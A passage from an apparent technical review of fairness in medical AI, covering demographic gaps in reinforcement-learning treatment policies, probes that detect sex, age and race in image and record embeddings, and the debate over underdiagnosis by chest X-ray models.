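Action fairness nearly removed the link between gender and the recommendation, but it made both groups slightly worse off and barely changed the gap in benefit (0.064 before, 0.067 after). The max-min policy narrowed the gap to 0.057 by lowering the value for women, without making men better off than under the unrestricted policy. These changes are small, and several are within the reported spread of up to 0.011.

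The result for men follows mathematically. Frauen and colleagues proved that if a policy may use the demographic attribute, the policy with the highest overall value can also be the best one for the worst-off group, because it can pick the best action for each kind of patient in each group. Max-min fairness makes a difference only when the policy must ignore the attribute.

In their simulated data, modelled on lending, the unrestricted policy had a value of 0.74 for one group and 1.46 for the other. Requiring action fairness cut the first group's value to about 0.01 and left the second's almost unchanged, because the policy now made the decisions that suited the larger group. Adding the max-min goal brought both groups to 0.73, which returned the first group to roughly its original value but halved the second's. The researchers designed these data to make the goals conflict, so real conflicts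 may be much milder, as they were in Oregon.

### Gender gaps from ordinary inputs

A policy can also serve one gender better because of inputs that have no obvious connection with gender. *Investigating Gender Fairness in Machine Learning-driven Personalized Care for Chronic Pain* (Gajane, Newman and colleagues, 2024) studied a ten-week programme of cognitive behavioural therapy for US veterans with back pain. Each week an algorithm chose a recorded message, a 15-minute call or a 45-minute call with a therapist. In the original trial, 37% of patients in the programme had a meaningful reduction in pain-related disability after six months, compared with 19% of those who had standard therapist calls. The programme also used less than half the therapist time.

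The researchers retrained a policy on different sets of inputs, none of which included gender. The reward combined changes in walking with how much pain interfered with the patient's life, minus a small penalty for using a therapist's time.

| Inputs | Average reward, men | Average reward, women |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.446 | 0.457 |
| Without either question on pain interference | 0.434 | 0.416 |
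| Without the first question | 0.439 | 0.427 |
| Without the second question | 0.442 | 0.430 |
| Without progress towards the step goal | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Without sleep quality and duration | 0.455 | 0.458 |

Women did better than men with all eight inputs, but worse than men when the researchers removed either a question on pain interference or the step goal. Removing the two sleep inputs gave both groups their highest reward, with no significant difference between them, so in this case the same choice was best for both fairness and average performance.

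The evidence is weaker than the p-values of 0.01 to 0.05 suggest. Only about 21 of the 168 patients (12.5%) were women. The full sample could supply at most 1,680 weekly records, yet each simulation ran for 50,000 interactions, so it had to reuse or simulate patient data. The reported effect sizes and p-values are consistent with a comparison of 100 simulation runs with 100 others. They indicate that the gap is stable across runs, which is much easier to establish than a gap between women and men in general. Gajane and colleagues also say the clinical significance of the differences is unclear.

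They then built an algorithm that learns which inputs to use, giving equal weight to the average reward and to the gap between men and women. The treatment policy still does not use gender, but the developers need to record it to calculate the gap. Even with a good initial guess, the algorithm chose the best set of inputs only 74% of the time between interactions 5,001 and 10,000, and a programme of this size would finish long before then.

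### Separate safety thresholds in Medicaid care

Care teams for Medicaid patients decide each week whom to contact and how, from a text message to a home visit. *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* reports that a learned policy reduced acute care events by 12 percentage points compared with usual practice and improved fairness measures.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, use demographics for a different purpose. The researchers work at Waymark, a company that runs such programmes. Their method first predicts the risk of an adverse event, such as an emergency, and treats a patient's state as safe if the risk falls below a threshold. A policy then learns to imitate what staff did in the safe states. Each group has its own threshold, which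 the developers can set in one of two ways:

- Equal coverage: the filter accepts the same share of states in every group, about 90%.
- Capped harm: the filter accepts as many states as possible in each group while keeping the rate of adverse events below a common limit.

A filter with equal coverage accepts the same share of states from each group, but more of the accepted states can be dangerous in a high-risk group. If the filter rejects the riskiest 10% of each group's states, and 20% of one group's states lead to an adverse event, then at least 11% of that group's accepted states will still lead to one. In a group where only 5% of states lead to an adverse event, a perfect risk model could reject them all.

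With thresholds set for equal coverage by race, the filter accepted between 87.5% and 88.1% of states in each group. Thresholds set this way guarantee similar acceptance rates, so the result is little evidence that patients would receive fairer care. With harm capped, the filter accepted over 99% of states in every group, so it had almost no effect.

The estimated values are even less informative. The new method and a version with one threshold for everybody both scored −0.165941, and plain imitation of staff scored −0.165938. Basu and colleagues attribute the similarity to rare adverse events and a deliberately simple evaluation model. Another reason is that the policy recommends nearly the same mix of actions for everyone. Its largest listed coefficient is 0.004, so a change of one standard deviation in a patient's age, previous reward or time in the programme would alter the odds of an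 action by less than half a percent. With so little variation between patients, the policy could show almost no difference between groups.

### Confounding by severity

Sicker patients with sepsis receive more treatment and die more often, so treatment can look harmful when the state does not fully describe how ill a patient is. This problem, called confounding by severity, affects every comparison between groups.

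*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to states that mix different kinds of patients. Suppose a state contains 100 mild and 100 severe cases, and that a high dose lowers the death rate from 10% to 5% in mild cases and from 60% to 40% in severe ones. Doctors give the high dose to 20 of the mild patients and 80 of the severe ones. Of the 100 patients on the low dose, 20 die (8 mild and 12 severe). Of the 100 on the high dose, 33 die (1 mild and 32 severe). The algorithm will recommend the low dose for everyone in that state, although the high dose is better for both kinds of patient.

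Liu and colleagues grouped patients' measurements from 21,189 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III into 200 states. To make the states more uniform, they grouped patients by weighted combinations of measurements that correlated strongly with treatment, death and clinical status. This separated severe from mild cases more often, though not always. The resulting policy was still closer to minimal treatment than to what clinicians did, although it chose the largest fluid volumes for septic shock more often than clinicians did.

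This remedy could make demographic bias worse. If doctors treated one group differently, race or its proxies would correlate with treatment, so the search for such combinations would tend to keep them.

### Why a gap between groups is hard to read

Records may also show how sick patients are less clearly for one group than for another. *Potential source of bias in AI models* discusses this for lactate, a blood test that helps doctors judge how severe sepsis is. The chance of finding an abnormal result depends on how often staff run the test. Developers commonly fill in missing results with normal values, so an untested patient can look healthier than she is.

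The earlier example shows how this could affect a policy. Suppose the records separate mild from severe cases in Group 1 but not in Group 2, and that doctors treat both groups alike. The last row adds a Group 3, whose severity is also unrecorded. Doctors undertreated its severe patients, giving the high dose to 40 of 100 instead of 80.

| Group | Deaths on low dose | Deaths on high dose | Learned recommendation |
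|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mild | 10% | 5% | High dose |
| 1, severe | 60% | 40% | High dose |
| 2, severity not recorded | 20% | 33% | Low dose |
| 3, severity not recorded, undertreated | 31% | 28% | High dose |

If the policy can tell the groups apart, it will recommend less treatment for Group 2, even though doctors were not biased against that group. It recommends the better treatment for Group 3, because undertreatment weakened the link between severity and dose. A model that imitates doctors would repeat their undertreatment of Group 3, as the previous section described. A policy that learns from outcomes can instead favor the undertreated group, so a gap in its recommendations does not show which group doctors were biased against.

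In *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) propose a way to look directly for unequal sepsis care. They train a model to imitate how clinicians treated one group, apply it to the records of another group, and compare its choices with the treatment those patients received. If a model trained on men recommends more vasopressor for women than their doctors gave, the doctors may have treated women less aggressively at the same recorded severity.

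The data include 9,306 patients from MIMIC-IV and 54,594 from the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The imitation model predicted the dose category with an AUROC of 0.83. Plots of actual treatment in MIMIC-IV show that women generally received less vasopressor than men, while fluid volumes were similar until late in treatment. These plots do not adjust for severity, and Jeong and colleagues left measuring the gap between imitated and actual treatment to future work. Their study therefore provides a method and a reason to investigate unequal care, but does not estimate it.

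Neither Jeong and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured how much a learned policy's recommended doses differ by race or sex. To do so, researchers would have to compare equally ill patients, using measurements that are equally complete in each group. They would also have to retrain the policy from another random starting point to check whether the differences persist.

Severity can distort the reward as well as the state. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies to choose clot-preventing drugs for 44,894 Korean stroke patients, with a reward based mainly on disability three months later. One policy appeared to outperform doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Rhee then predicted each patient's disability from information available before treatment, which explained 70% of the variation, and rewarded the policy only for results better than predicted. After a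 similar correction for early deterioration, the advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). The correction may remove about a quarter of any real treatment effect, but that is too little to explain the fall.

The same problem arises when researchers compare a policy's value between groups. *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (2025) describes the single-threshold method that Basu and colleagues used as a baseline. It reports average returns of −0.150 for Black patients, −0.177 for White patients and −0.206 for Hispanic patients, where a return is the sum of penalties for recorded adverse events. Returns could differ this much under identical treatment if the groups began with different health or if their emergencies were not equally likely to be recorded. Rhee's correction would account for differences in recorded health, but not for illness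 that nobody tested for.

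## How is demographic information in a representation measured?

A downstream model can give women and men different recommendations only if their representations differ. Audits therefore often start by checking how well a classifier, usually the small probe introduced earlier, can predict sex, age or race from the embedding alone. The probe's score depends on its design, the patients chosen and the race categories used, as well as on the encoder, so two studies of the same encoder can get quite different results.

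### Training a probe

The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the encoder and compute an embedding for every image or record.
2. Split the data by patient, so that nobody appears in both the training set and the test set. Sharma used 6,713 eye photographs from only 3,358 patients, with both eyes of nearly every patient. If one eye were in each set, a probe could score well just by recognising the patient.
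3. Fit a linear probe to the training set. For an embedding z it computes the score w·z + b, which means multiplying each number in z by a weight and adding up the results.
4. Fit a nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP).
5. Calculate each probe's AUROC on the test patients, and compare it with 0.5 and with a control.

One control is to reassign the demographic labels at random among patients and repeat the procedure. The AUROC should fall to about 0.5. If it stays higher, the test has a flaw, such as the same patients appearing in both sets.

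Another control uses an encoder with the same design but random weights. Its output still depends on the image, so a probe may score above 0.5 even though the encoder has learned nothing. Only the trained encoder's improvement over this score comes from training.

Askari and Golnari compared three encoders by fitting linear probes to their representations of chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public Stanford dataset. One of the encoders was trained on ordinary photographs.

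| Encoder | Training images | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Scientific images with text | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | Ordinary photographs | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

DINOv2 encoded all three attributes more strongly than BiomedCLIP, so an encoder can encode demographic information from an X-ray without training on medical data.

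### Why use two kinds of probe?

A linear probe can miss information that an embedding contains. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and each row of this table represents the same number of patients.

| First number | Second number | Sex | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Woman | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | Woman | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | Man | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | Man | −1 |

A linear probe gives the two kinds of women opposite scores, whatever its weights, and does the same for the two kinds of men, so its AUROC is 0.5. A nonlinear probe that learns to multiply the two numbers reaches an AUROC of 1.0.

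The gap between the two probes' scores indicates how easily a downstream model could use the demographic information. If the linear probe scores well, even a linear classifier could use it. If only the nonlinear probe scores well, a neural network could use it, but a linear classifier could not do so directly. Askari and Golnari produced a large gap by removing the linear signal for demographics from RAD-DINO's embeddings. The linear probe's AUROC for sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683, while the nonlinear probe's fell only from 0.998 to 0.994.

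A more flexible probe can score lower on new patients than a simpler one, because it can fit quirks of the training patients. For race in the original BiomedCLIP embeddings, the nonlinear probe scored 0.68 and the linear probe 0.70.

### Race in X-rays and scans

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that neural networks can accurately identify a patient's race from a scan, which radiologists widely believed was almost impossible. They used nine datasets to train networks to predict self-reported race from images alone. The chest X-ray networks distinguished Asian, Black and White patients, and the others distinguished only Black from White patients. The table gives the reported AUROCs, with all the slices of a CT scan combined.

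| Images | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.91 | Not reported |
| Hand X-rays | 0.87 | Not reported |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | Not reported |

The researchers then degraded the chest X-rays to find out where the signal was. The networks still predicted race better than chance from images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. Adding noise lowered the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. The networks could also predict race after the researchers filtered out everything except fine detail, leaving images that the radiologists on the team could not recognize as X-rays. In most cases, the networks predicted race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole.

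The researchers also tested several simple explanations for how the networks predicted race from X-rays. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and recorded diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together reached 0.65, far below the X-ray networks. Removing the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, left the AUROC for Black patients at about 0.95. Networks trained on images from a single hospital location or one type of equipment could still predict race.

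However, when the researchers trained a network on data with the same mix of diseases in each racial group, its AUROC was only 0.75. Disease may therefore explain more than the test with recorded diagnoses suggests, although balancing the data may also have left fewer images for training. The researchers did not identify which features the networks used, which could be a combination of many small differences.

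Gichoya and colleagues' results conflict with a study by Jabbour and colleagues, which reached an AUROC of only 0.66 on chest X-rays from 1,296 patients. Gichoya's team suggests that the way Jabbour's team reused networks trained on other datasets may have lowered the score.

All these networks were trained specifically to predict race, so their scores measure how much information about race the images contain. An encoder trained for another purpose may retain less of that information. On CheXpert, Gichoya's network reached 0.98, while Askari and Golnari's linear probes of RAD-DINO reached 0.78 to 0.80, depending on how the probes were trained. The two studies sampled and grouped patients differently, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

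### What foundation models retain

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes a probe of CheXzero, a foundation model trained without demographic labels to match chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. The researchers selected 480 X-rays from the MIMIC database, with equal numbers of patients in each sex, age and race group, so a probe tested on them could not score highly for race merely by detecting age or sex.

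A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 for sex, 0.94 for identifying patients aged 18 to 40, and 0.78 for identifying Black patients. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging, labelled the same X-rays. They did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than guessing on race.

The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled examples, while the radiologists had no practice at the task. The comparison shows that radiologists do not normally see race in an X-ray, but a person trained to do so might do better. The reported 95% interval for Black patients, 0.77 to 0.78, also looks too narrow. With 120 Black patients among 480, a standard formula gives a margin of about 0.05 either way.

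CheXzero can also compare an image with a sentence, so the researchers used sentences that stated a patient's sex, age or race to predict these attributes. This worked less well than the probe, so comparing images with sentences can underestimate how much demographic information a representation contains.

In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) probed CheXzero and five other models that learn from images paired with text. They split 8,950 images from MIMIC's official test set by patient into training and test sets for the probes. Besides linear and MLP probes, they used k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), which predicts a patient's group from the most similar embeddings in the training set.

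| Model | Sex, linear | Sex, k-NN | Sex, MLP | Race, linear | Race, k-NN | Race, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Biovil | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Biovil-t | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| CheXzero | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

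An auditor who used only a linear probe would conclude that MedCLIP barely encodes sex, although the MLP reached 0.94. The auditor would also find almost no race information in most of the models if k-NN were the only test. A likely reason is that k-NN weights every number in the embedding equally, so differences in illness or posture can hide a weak signal for race.

The linear probe's AUROC for sex in CheXzero was 0.75 here but 0.92 in the study with the radiologists. Both studies used MIMIC, but they used different images and may have read the embedding from different layers. The linear probes may also have been poorly fitted. For race in BioViL, the linear probe scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, while the MLP probe reached 0.70. A low score from a single probe is therefore weak evidence that an attribute is absent from the representation.

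### Comparing distributions without a probe

Researchers can also look for demographic differences without training a classifier. They first simplify the embeddings with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each patient gets a score on each of these directions, called components, and the researchers compare the scores between groups.

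Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, applied this method to a foundation model trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. The model's developers did not release its weights, but outside researchers could submit images and receive embeddings. Glocker and colleagues compared the model with an ordinary network trained to detect disease on CheXpert. They sampled 3,000 CheXpert patients, 1,000 from each of three racial groups, and adjusted the sample for differences in age and disease.

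They compared groups with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If F_A(x) is the share of group A with a score of at most x, the test measures the largest gap between two groups:

D = max over x of |F_A(x) − F_B(x)|

For example, if 60% of women and 45% of men score below some value, D is at least 0.15. The researchers made four comparisons on each of the first three components, one between the sexes and three between pairs of racial groups. Ten of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant for the foundation model, compared with four for the ordinary network. The first three components mainly separated patients with disease from those without it, so the foundation model partly mixed demographics with the features most useful for diagnosis.

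The number of significant tests does not measure how strongly a model encodes an attribute. With 1,000 patients in each group, a D of about 0.06 is enough for significance at the 5% level before correcting for multiple tests. A larger sample would make even smaller differences significant.

PCA can also miss an attribute. When Sourget and colleagues plotted the first two components and coloured the points by sex, race or age, they saw no clear pattern, although their MLP probes could predict all three. PCA selects the directions with the most variation, and an attribute may lie along directions that vary little. Sourget and colleagues also compared the average embeddings of different groups and found small differences spread over many dimensions. A probe can combine these differences to predict an attribute, even though a plot of two components cannot show them.

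Automated checks can report demographic signals that don't exist. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods for finding demographic signals in embeddings. Of the 12 methods tested on artificial data with no signal, three reported one every time. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree eliminated the false positives.

On CheXpert embeddings from seven encoders, six to eight of the 13 methods flagged sex. Without the three unreliable methods, three to five of the remaining ten did. Within every encoder, the same methods flagged age and race, although the two attributes are very different. Yes-or-no results are too crude to compare how strongly an encoder represents each attribute, so an audit should also report AUROCs.

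### When a probe detects something else

A probe can predict race from age, sex, illness or equipment if these differ between racial groups. Suppose a network detects sex perfectly but learns nothing else about race. If 80% of White patients are men and 80% of non-White patients are women, a probe can classify every man as White and every woman as non-White. It will be right for 80% of patients in each group, so its AUROC for race is (0.80 + 0.80)/2 = 0.80.

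Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, deliberately created such imbalances in heart ultrasound videos from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. As they increased the imbalance in age or sex between White and non-White patients, the AUROC for predicting race rose from 0.53 to as much as 0.85. At the greatest imbalance, it approached the network's AUROC for predicting age or sex.

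The paper describes this as an effect of the training data, but the test patients must have had a similar imbalance. A network that had learned only to detect sex would score 0.5 when predicting race on a test set with the same share of men in each racial group. Balancing the test set is therefore an effective check for any recorded confounder.

The real imbalance in sex was much smaller. Men made up 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients, so a model that detected sex perfectly could distinguish these groups by sex alone with an AUROC of about 0.52. When Duffy and colleagues matched the share of men across racial groups, the AUROC for identifying White patients fell only from 0.59 to 0.57.

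Illness is a more likely explanation. A list of each patient's other conditions, such as high blood pressure and kidney disease, predicted whether the patient was White with an AUROC of 0.62, similar to the result from a single ultrasound view. But combining four video views raised the AUROC to 0.71, so the recorded conditions may not fully explain how well the videos predict this.

Duffy and colleagues conclude that their networks could not reliably predict race and that confounding could explain most of the performance they did achieve. This conclusion is reasonable for heart ultrasound but does not easily extend to chest X-rays. In Gichoya and colleagues' study, the measured confounders predicted race with an AUC of only 0.65, while the images reached about 0.98. Unrecorded confounders could still contribute in both studies.

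### Demographics in tissue slides

The largest of these studies, *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.3 million pathology slides, which hold thin slices of stained tissue, from 257,322 patients in New York's Mount Sinai health system. A frozen encoder turned each small tile of a slide into 384 numbers. A second network, much more flexible than a linear probe, learned how much weight to give each tile and combined the tiles' numbers to predict sex, age group or race.

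| Attribute | Organs tested | Average AUROC | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 19 | 0.828 | 0.594 (pancreas) | 0.970 (stomach) |
| Age group | 25 | 0.733 | 0.545 (pancreas) | 0.882 (breast) |
| Race | 25 | 0.662 | 0.526 (pancreas) | 0.793 (skin) |

The researchers left out organs such as the prostate and ovary when predicting sex, since the organ would reveal the patient's sex. They then checked whether diagnosis explained the results. In the breast slides, for example, a network could use fibroadenoma, a benign lump, as a clue to age, because patients aged 20 to 34 made up 30.3% of cases in a group dominated by fibroadenoma but only 10.2% of all cases.

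To control for diagnosis, they grouped cases with similar written diagnoses and calculated the AUROC within each group. The average AUROC fell by 0.022 for age, 0.012 for race and 0.010 for sex. Differences between these broad diagnostic groups therefore explain little of the demographic signal, although differences within a group could explain more.

The researchers also trained new networks on small sets of cases, each with one case from every demographic group. When the cases in a set also had similar diagnoses, the average AUROC for sex was 0.697, compared with 0.822 from ordinary training with balanced groups. When they formed the sets without regard to diagnosis, the average was 0.702, so matching the diagnoses accounted for only 0.005 of the fall and the new training method accounted for the rest.

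Another weakness of the age results is that tissue from the same patient could appear in both the training set and the test set. The researchers split the data by patient for sex and race, but by case for age, because patients can have tissue taken at different ages. The overlap could have raised the age scores, though the effect is probably limited because there were only about 1.3 cases per patient.

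Staining and scanning can also reveal where a slide came from, as in the cancer collection described earlier. Mount Sinai stains and scans its routine slides centrally, which reduces this problem. But the study did not test the networks on slides from another health system.

### Race categories and pretraining data

A probe's score for race depends partly on how researchers define the categories. Mount Sinai's data have a separate category for Hispanic or Latino patients, which the labels that Askari and Golnari used lack. Gichoya and colleagues excluded Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them inconsistently, and Native American patients because there were too few. Askari and Golnari excluded everyone recorded as "Unknown" or "Other".

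Such exclusions can raise the average score. In the pathology study by Chen and colleagues, the AUROC for "Other" was close to chance. This category combines Pacific Islander, Native American and all remaining patients, who may have little in common for a probe to detect. The embeddings may still contain information about some of these groups despite the low score.

Overlap between an encoder's training data and the probe's test data can also distort the result. An encoder may represent images it was trained on differently from new ones, and separating the probe's training and test patients does not prevent this. RAD-DINO's training data included CheXpert, so Askari and Golnari treat its CheXpert results as an upper bound for encoders trained on X-rays. CheXzero was trained on MIMIC, which also supplied the 480 X-rays in the comparison with radiologists. The paper does not state whether those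 images were in CheXzero's training data.

### Health records and written reports

Probe scores need a different interpretation for coded health records, which list diagnoses, procedures and drugs, because some encoders of these records receive demographics as inputs. *General Demographic Foundation Models for Enhancing Predictive Performance Across Diseases and Populations* describes encoders that add demographic embeddings to the embeddings of diagnosis codes, and others that leave demographics out. If an encoder receives age as an input, a high probe score for age only confirms that the encoder kept it. A high score is more informative for an attribute the encoder never received, because the information must have come from proxies in the record.

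Written records can contain such proxies, as the study of redacted nursing notes found. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* looked for race in embeddings of cancer pathology reports, which describe tissue and do not explicitly mention race. The researchers compared the features that helped predict race with those that helped identify the site of the cancer. Few features helped with both, and those that did contributed much more to identifying the site than to predicting race.

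## Does the model use the demographics it encodes, and is that why its errors differ between groups?

Chest X-ray models often make more errors for some groups of patients than for others, and probes can predict sex and race from the models' embeddings. The encoded demographics might explain the difference in errors, but a classifier does not necessarily use all the information in its embedding, and error rates can also differ because the groups differ in age, illness or label quality.

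### Underdiagnosis in chest X-ray models

Much of the debate concerns one result. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on three public datasets with 707,626 X-rays in total. They focused on the label "no finding", which means that the X-ray shows none of the listed conditions. For each group g they measured

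underdiagnosis rate = P(model predicts "no finding" | patient has a finding, group g)

This is the false-positive rate of the "no finding" label, so a false positive here is a missed illness.

In the MIMIC images, the network more often labelled ill patients as healthy if they were women, under 20, Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid. The rate was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The network was also less likely to flag healthy patients in these groups as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, because a network that was simply less accurate for a group would make more errors of both kinds.

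The pattern was similar in CheXpert for sex and age. In the third dataset, men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates, but the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* also reports large gaps for CheXzero, whose underdiagnosis rates differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

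The networks in the 2021 study received only images, so any use of race or sex had to come from the pixels. But Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the study could not separate bias in the networks from bias in the data. The groups differed in age and in how often they were healthy. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of the images of women over 40 had the "no finding" label, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40. When groups differ this much, using one threshold for everyone will usually produce different error rates.

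Their other objection is that the labels may be biased. Suppose 100 patients in a group are ill, but doctors recorded 20 of them as healthy. If a test uses the doctors' labels, a network that copies the doctors will appear to make no errors, while one that correctly recognises all 100 as ill will appear to make 20. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split their training and test sets at random from the same data, so any such bias would affect both. Software had also extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. For "no finding" in CheXpert, its F1 score against radiologists' own labels was only 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement.

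In *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) likewise argued that researchers must account for confounding factors before attributing a difference to a group.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already acknowledged that their labels might contain doctors' bias. They also argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even where disease is less common in one group, because a missed illness harms the patient either way. Bernhardt and colleagues accept that the harm may be the same, but the remedy depends on the cause. Developers can correct for differences in age or prevalence by reweighting the data or changing thresholds. If doctors systematically mislabelled images from one group, someone has to relabel the images.

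### Matching the groups in the test set

Differences in age can produce a racial gap in missed illness even if a model treats every race alike. Suppose a model misses illness in 40% of ill younger patients and 10% of ill older ones, whatever their race. If 60% of ill Black patients and 30% of ill White patients are young, the model will miss 28% of ill Black patients and 19% of ill White patients. The gap disappears in a test set where both groups have the same mix of ages.

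Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, used this idea to re-examine the underdiagnosis result. They trained networks of the same type on CheXpert and MIMIC, where the average Black patient was five to eight years younger than the average White patient. The test had four steps:

1. Choose one threshold for each label, so that the false-positive rate across all patients is 20%.
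2. Measure the error rates in each racial group.
3. Redraw the test set with replacement so that the groups have equal size, similar ages and the same prevalence of disease.
4. Measure the error rates again. Any gap that shrinks was due at least partly to the mix of patients.

The table gives false-positive rates before and after this resampling.

| Dataset and label | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
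|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, no finding | 20% | 20% | 23% | 20% |
| MIMIC, no finding | 19% | 20% | 25% | 21% |
| CheXpert, pleural effusion | 21% | 21% | 16% | 18% |
| MIMIC, pleural effusion | 22% | 22% | 15% | 16% |

After resampling, the gap between Black and White patients for "no finding" vanished in CheXpert and shrank from 6 points to 1 in MIMIC. The mix of patients therefore explains most of the racial gap in underdiagnosis in these networks. An ill Black patient in an ordinary clinic would still face the higher underdiagnosis rate, because the clinic's patients are not resampled.

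For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), most of the gap remained. After resampling, the networks detected the fluid in 72% of Black and 78% of White patients in CheXpert, and in 80% and 85% in MIMIC. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the networks are worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. Only the CheXpert results clearly support this, with an AUROC of 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients. In MIMIC, the AUROC was slightly higher for Black patients (0.90 vs. 0.89), so the networks distinguished patients with effusion from those without it just as well in this group, but gave Black patients lower scores.

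The researchers also tested each network on the other hospital's patients, and the gaps hardly changed. Black patients in CheXpert had a false-positive rate of 23% for "no finding" whichever hospital supplied the training data. This suggests that the gaps came from the test patients rather than something a network had learned at one hospital. However, both training sets were more than three-quarters White, and both took their labels from automatically processed reports, so a bias common to the two hospitals would still have affected the results.

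### Do race and disease share a direction in the embedding?

A probe cannot show whether a network uses race, because the same features can serve two unrelated tasks. Suppose an embedding has two independent, normally distributed numbers, x₁ and x₂, with the same variance. Disease depends on x₁ + x₂, and race depends on x₁ − x₂. A probe can predict race perfectly, and the disease classifier needs both numbers. But the sum and the difference are independent, so the disease score carries no information about race.

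Glocker and colleagues showed that a probe's score reveals little about whether a model uses race. They fitted probes for race to CheXpert embeddings from four networks. The probes identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78 for a disease-detection network trained on all patients, and 0.79 for one trained only on White patients, which could not have learned a shortcut based on differences between racial groups. The AUROC was also 0.78 for a network trained on ordinary photographs, and 0.67 for one with random weights. A successful probe is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a classifier uses race.

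They then tried multitask training, in which one network predicts disease, sex and race from a shared embedding. If race helped to predict disease, this might improve disease prediction and align the features for the two tasks. But the AUROC for both disease labels stayed within about 0.01 of the ordinary network's. In a principal component analysis of the CheXpert embeddings, sex appeared mainly in the first component, disease in the second, and race in the third and fourth. Because components are at right angles to each other, the strongest signals for race and disease pointed in different directions.

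Glocker and colleagues found that the ordinary network encoded race much less strongly than the multitask network, with an average AUROC for race about 0.17 lower. They use this to answer the objection that supplying race during training would add nothing if the ordinary network already inferred race and used it.

Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that their networks used race, but they warn that their methods could miss weak associations. Heavy use of race is therefore unlikely, but a smaller effect is possible. Principal components show only the largest patterns, and the ordinary network's scores for effusion were distributed differently for Black patients than for White or Asian patients.

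### Shortcut testing

A more direct approach is to change how strongly a network encodes an attribute and see whether its fairness changes too. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a test for attributes like age, which can be a legitimate clue to disease. In this test, using age counts as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

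The network has a shared feature extractor and two outputs, one for disease and one for age. During training, the shared layers follow the combined gradient

∇L_disease + λ∇L_age

where each L is a prediction error. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training. A positive λ pushes the shared layers towards features that predict age, and a negative λ pushes them away. The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Train the network with 25 values of λ and five random starting points for each, which gives 125 models.
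2. Freeze each model, fit a linear probe for age to its features, and record the probe's average error in years. A smaller error means stronger encoding.
3. Measure how each model's error rates change with age.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness across the models. If fairness consistently worsens as encoding gets stronger, the model is using a shortcut.

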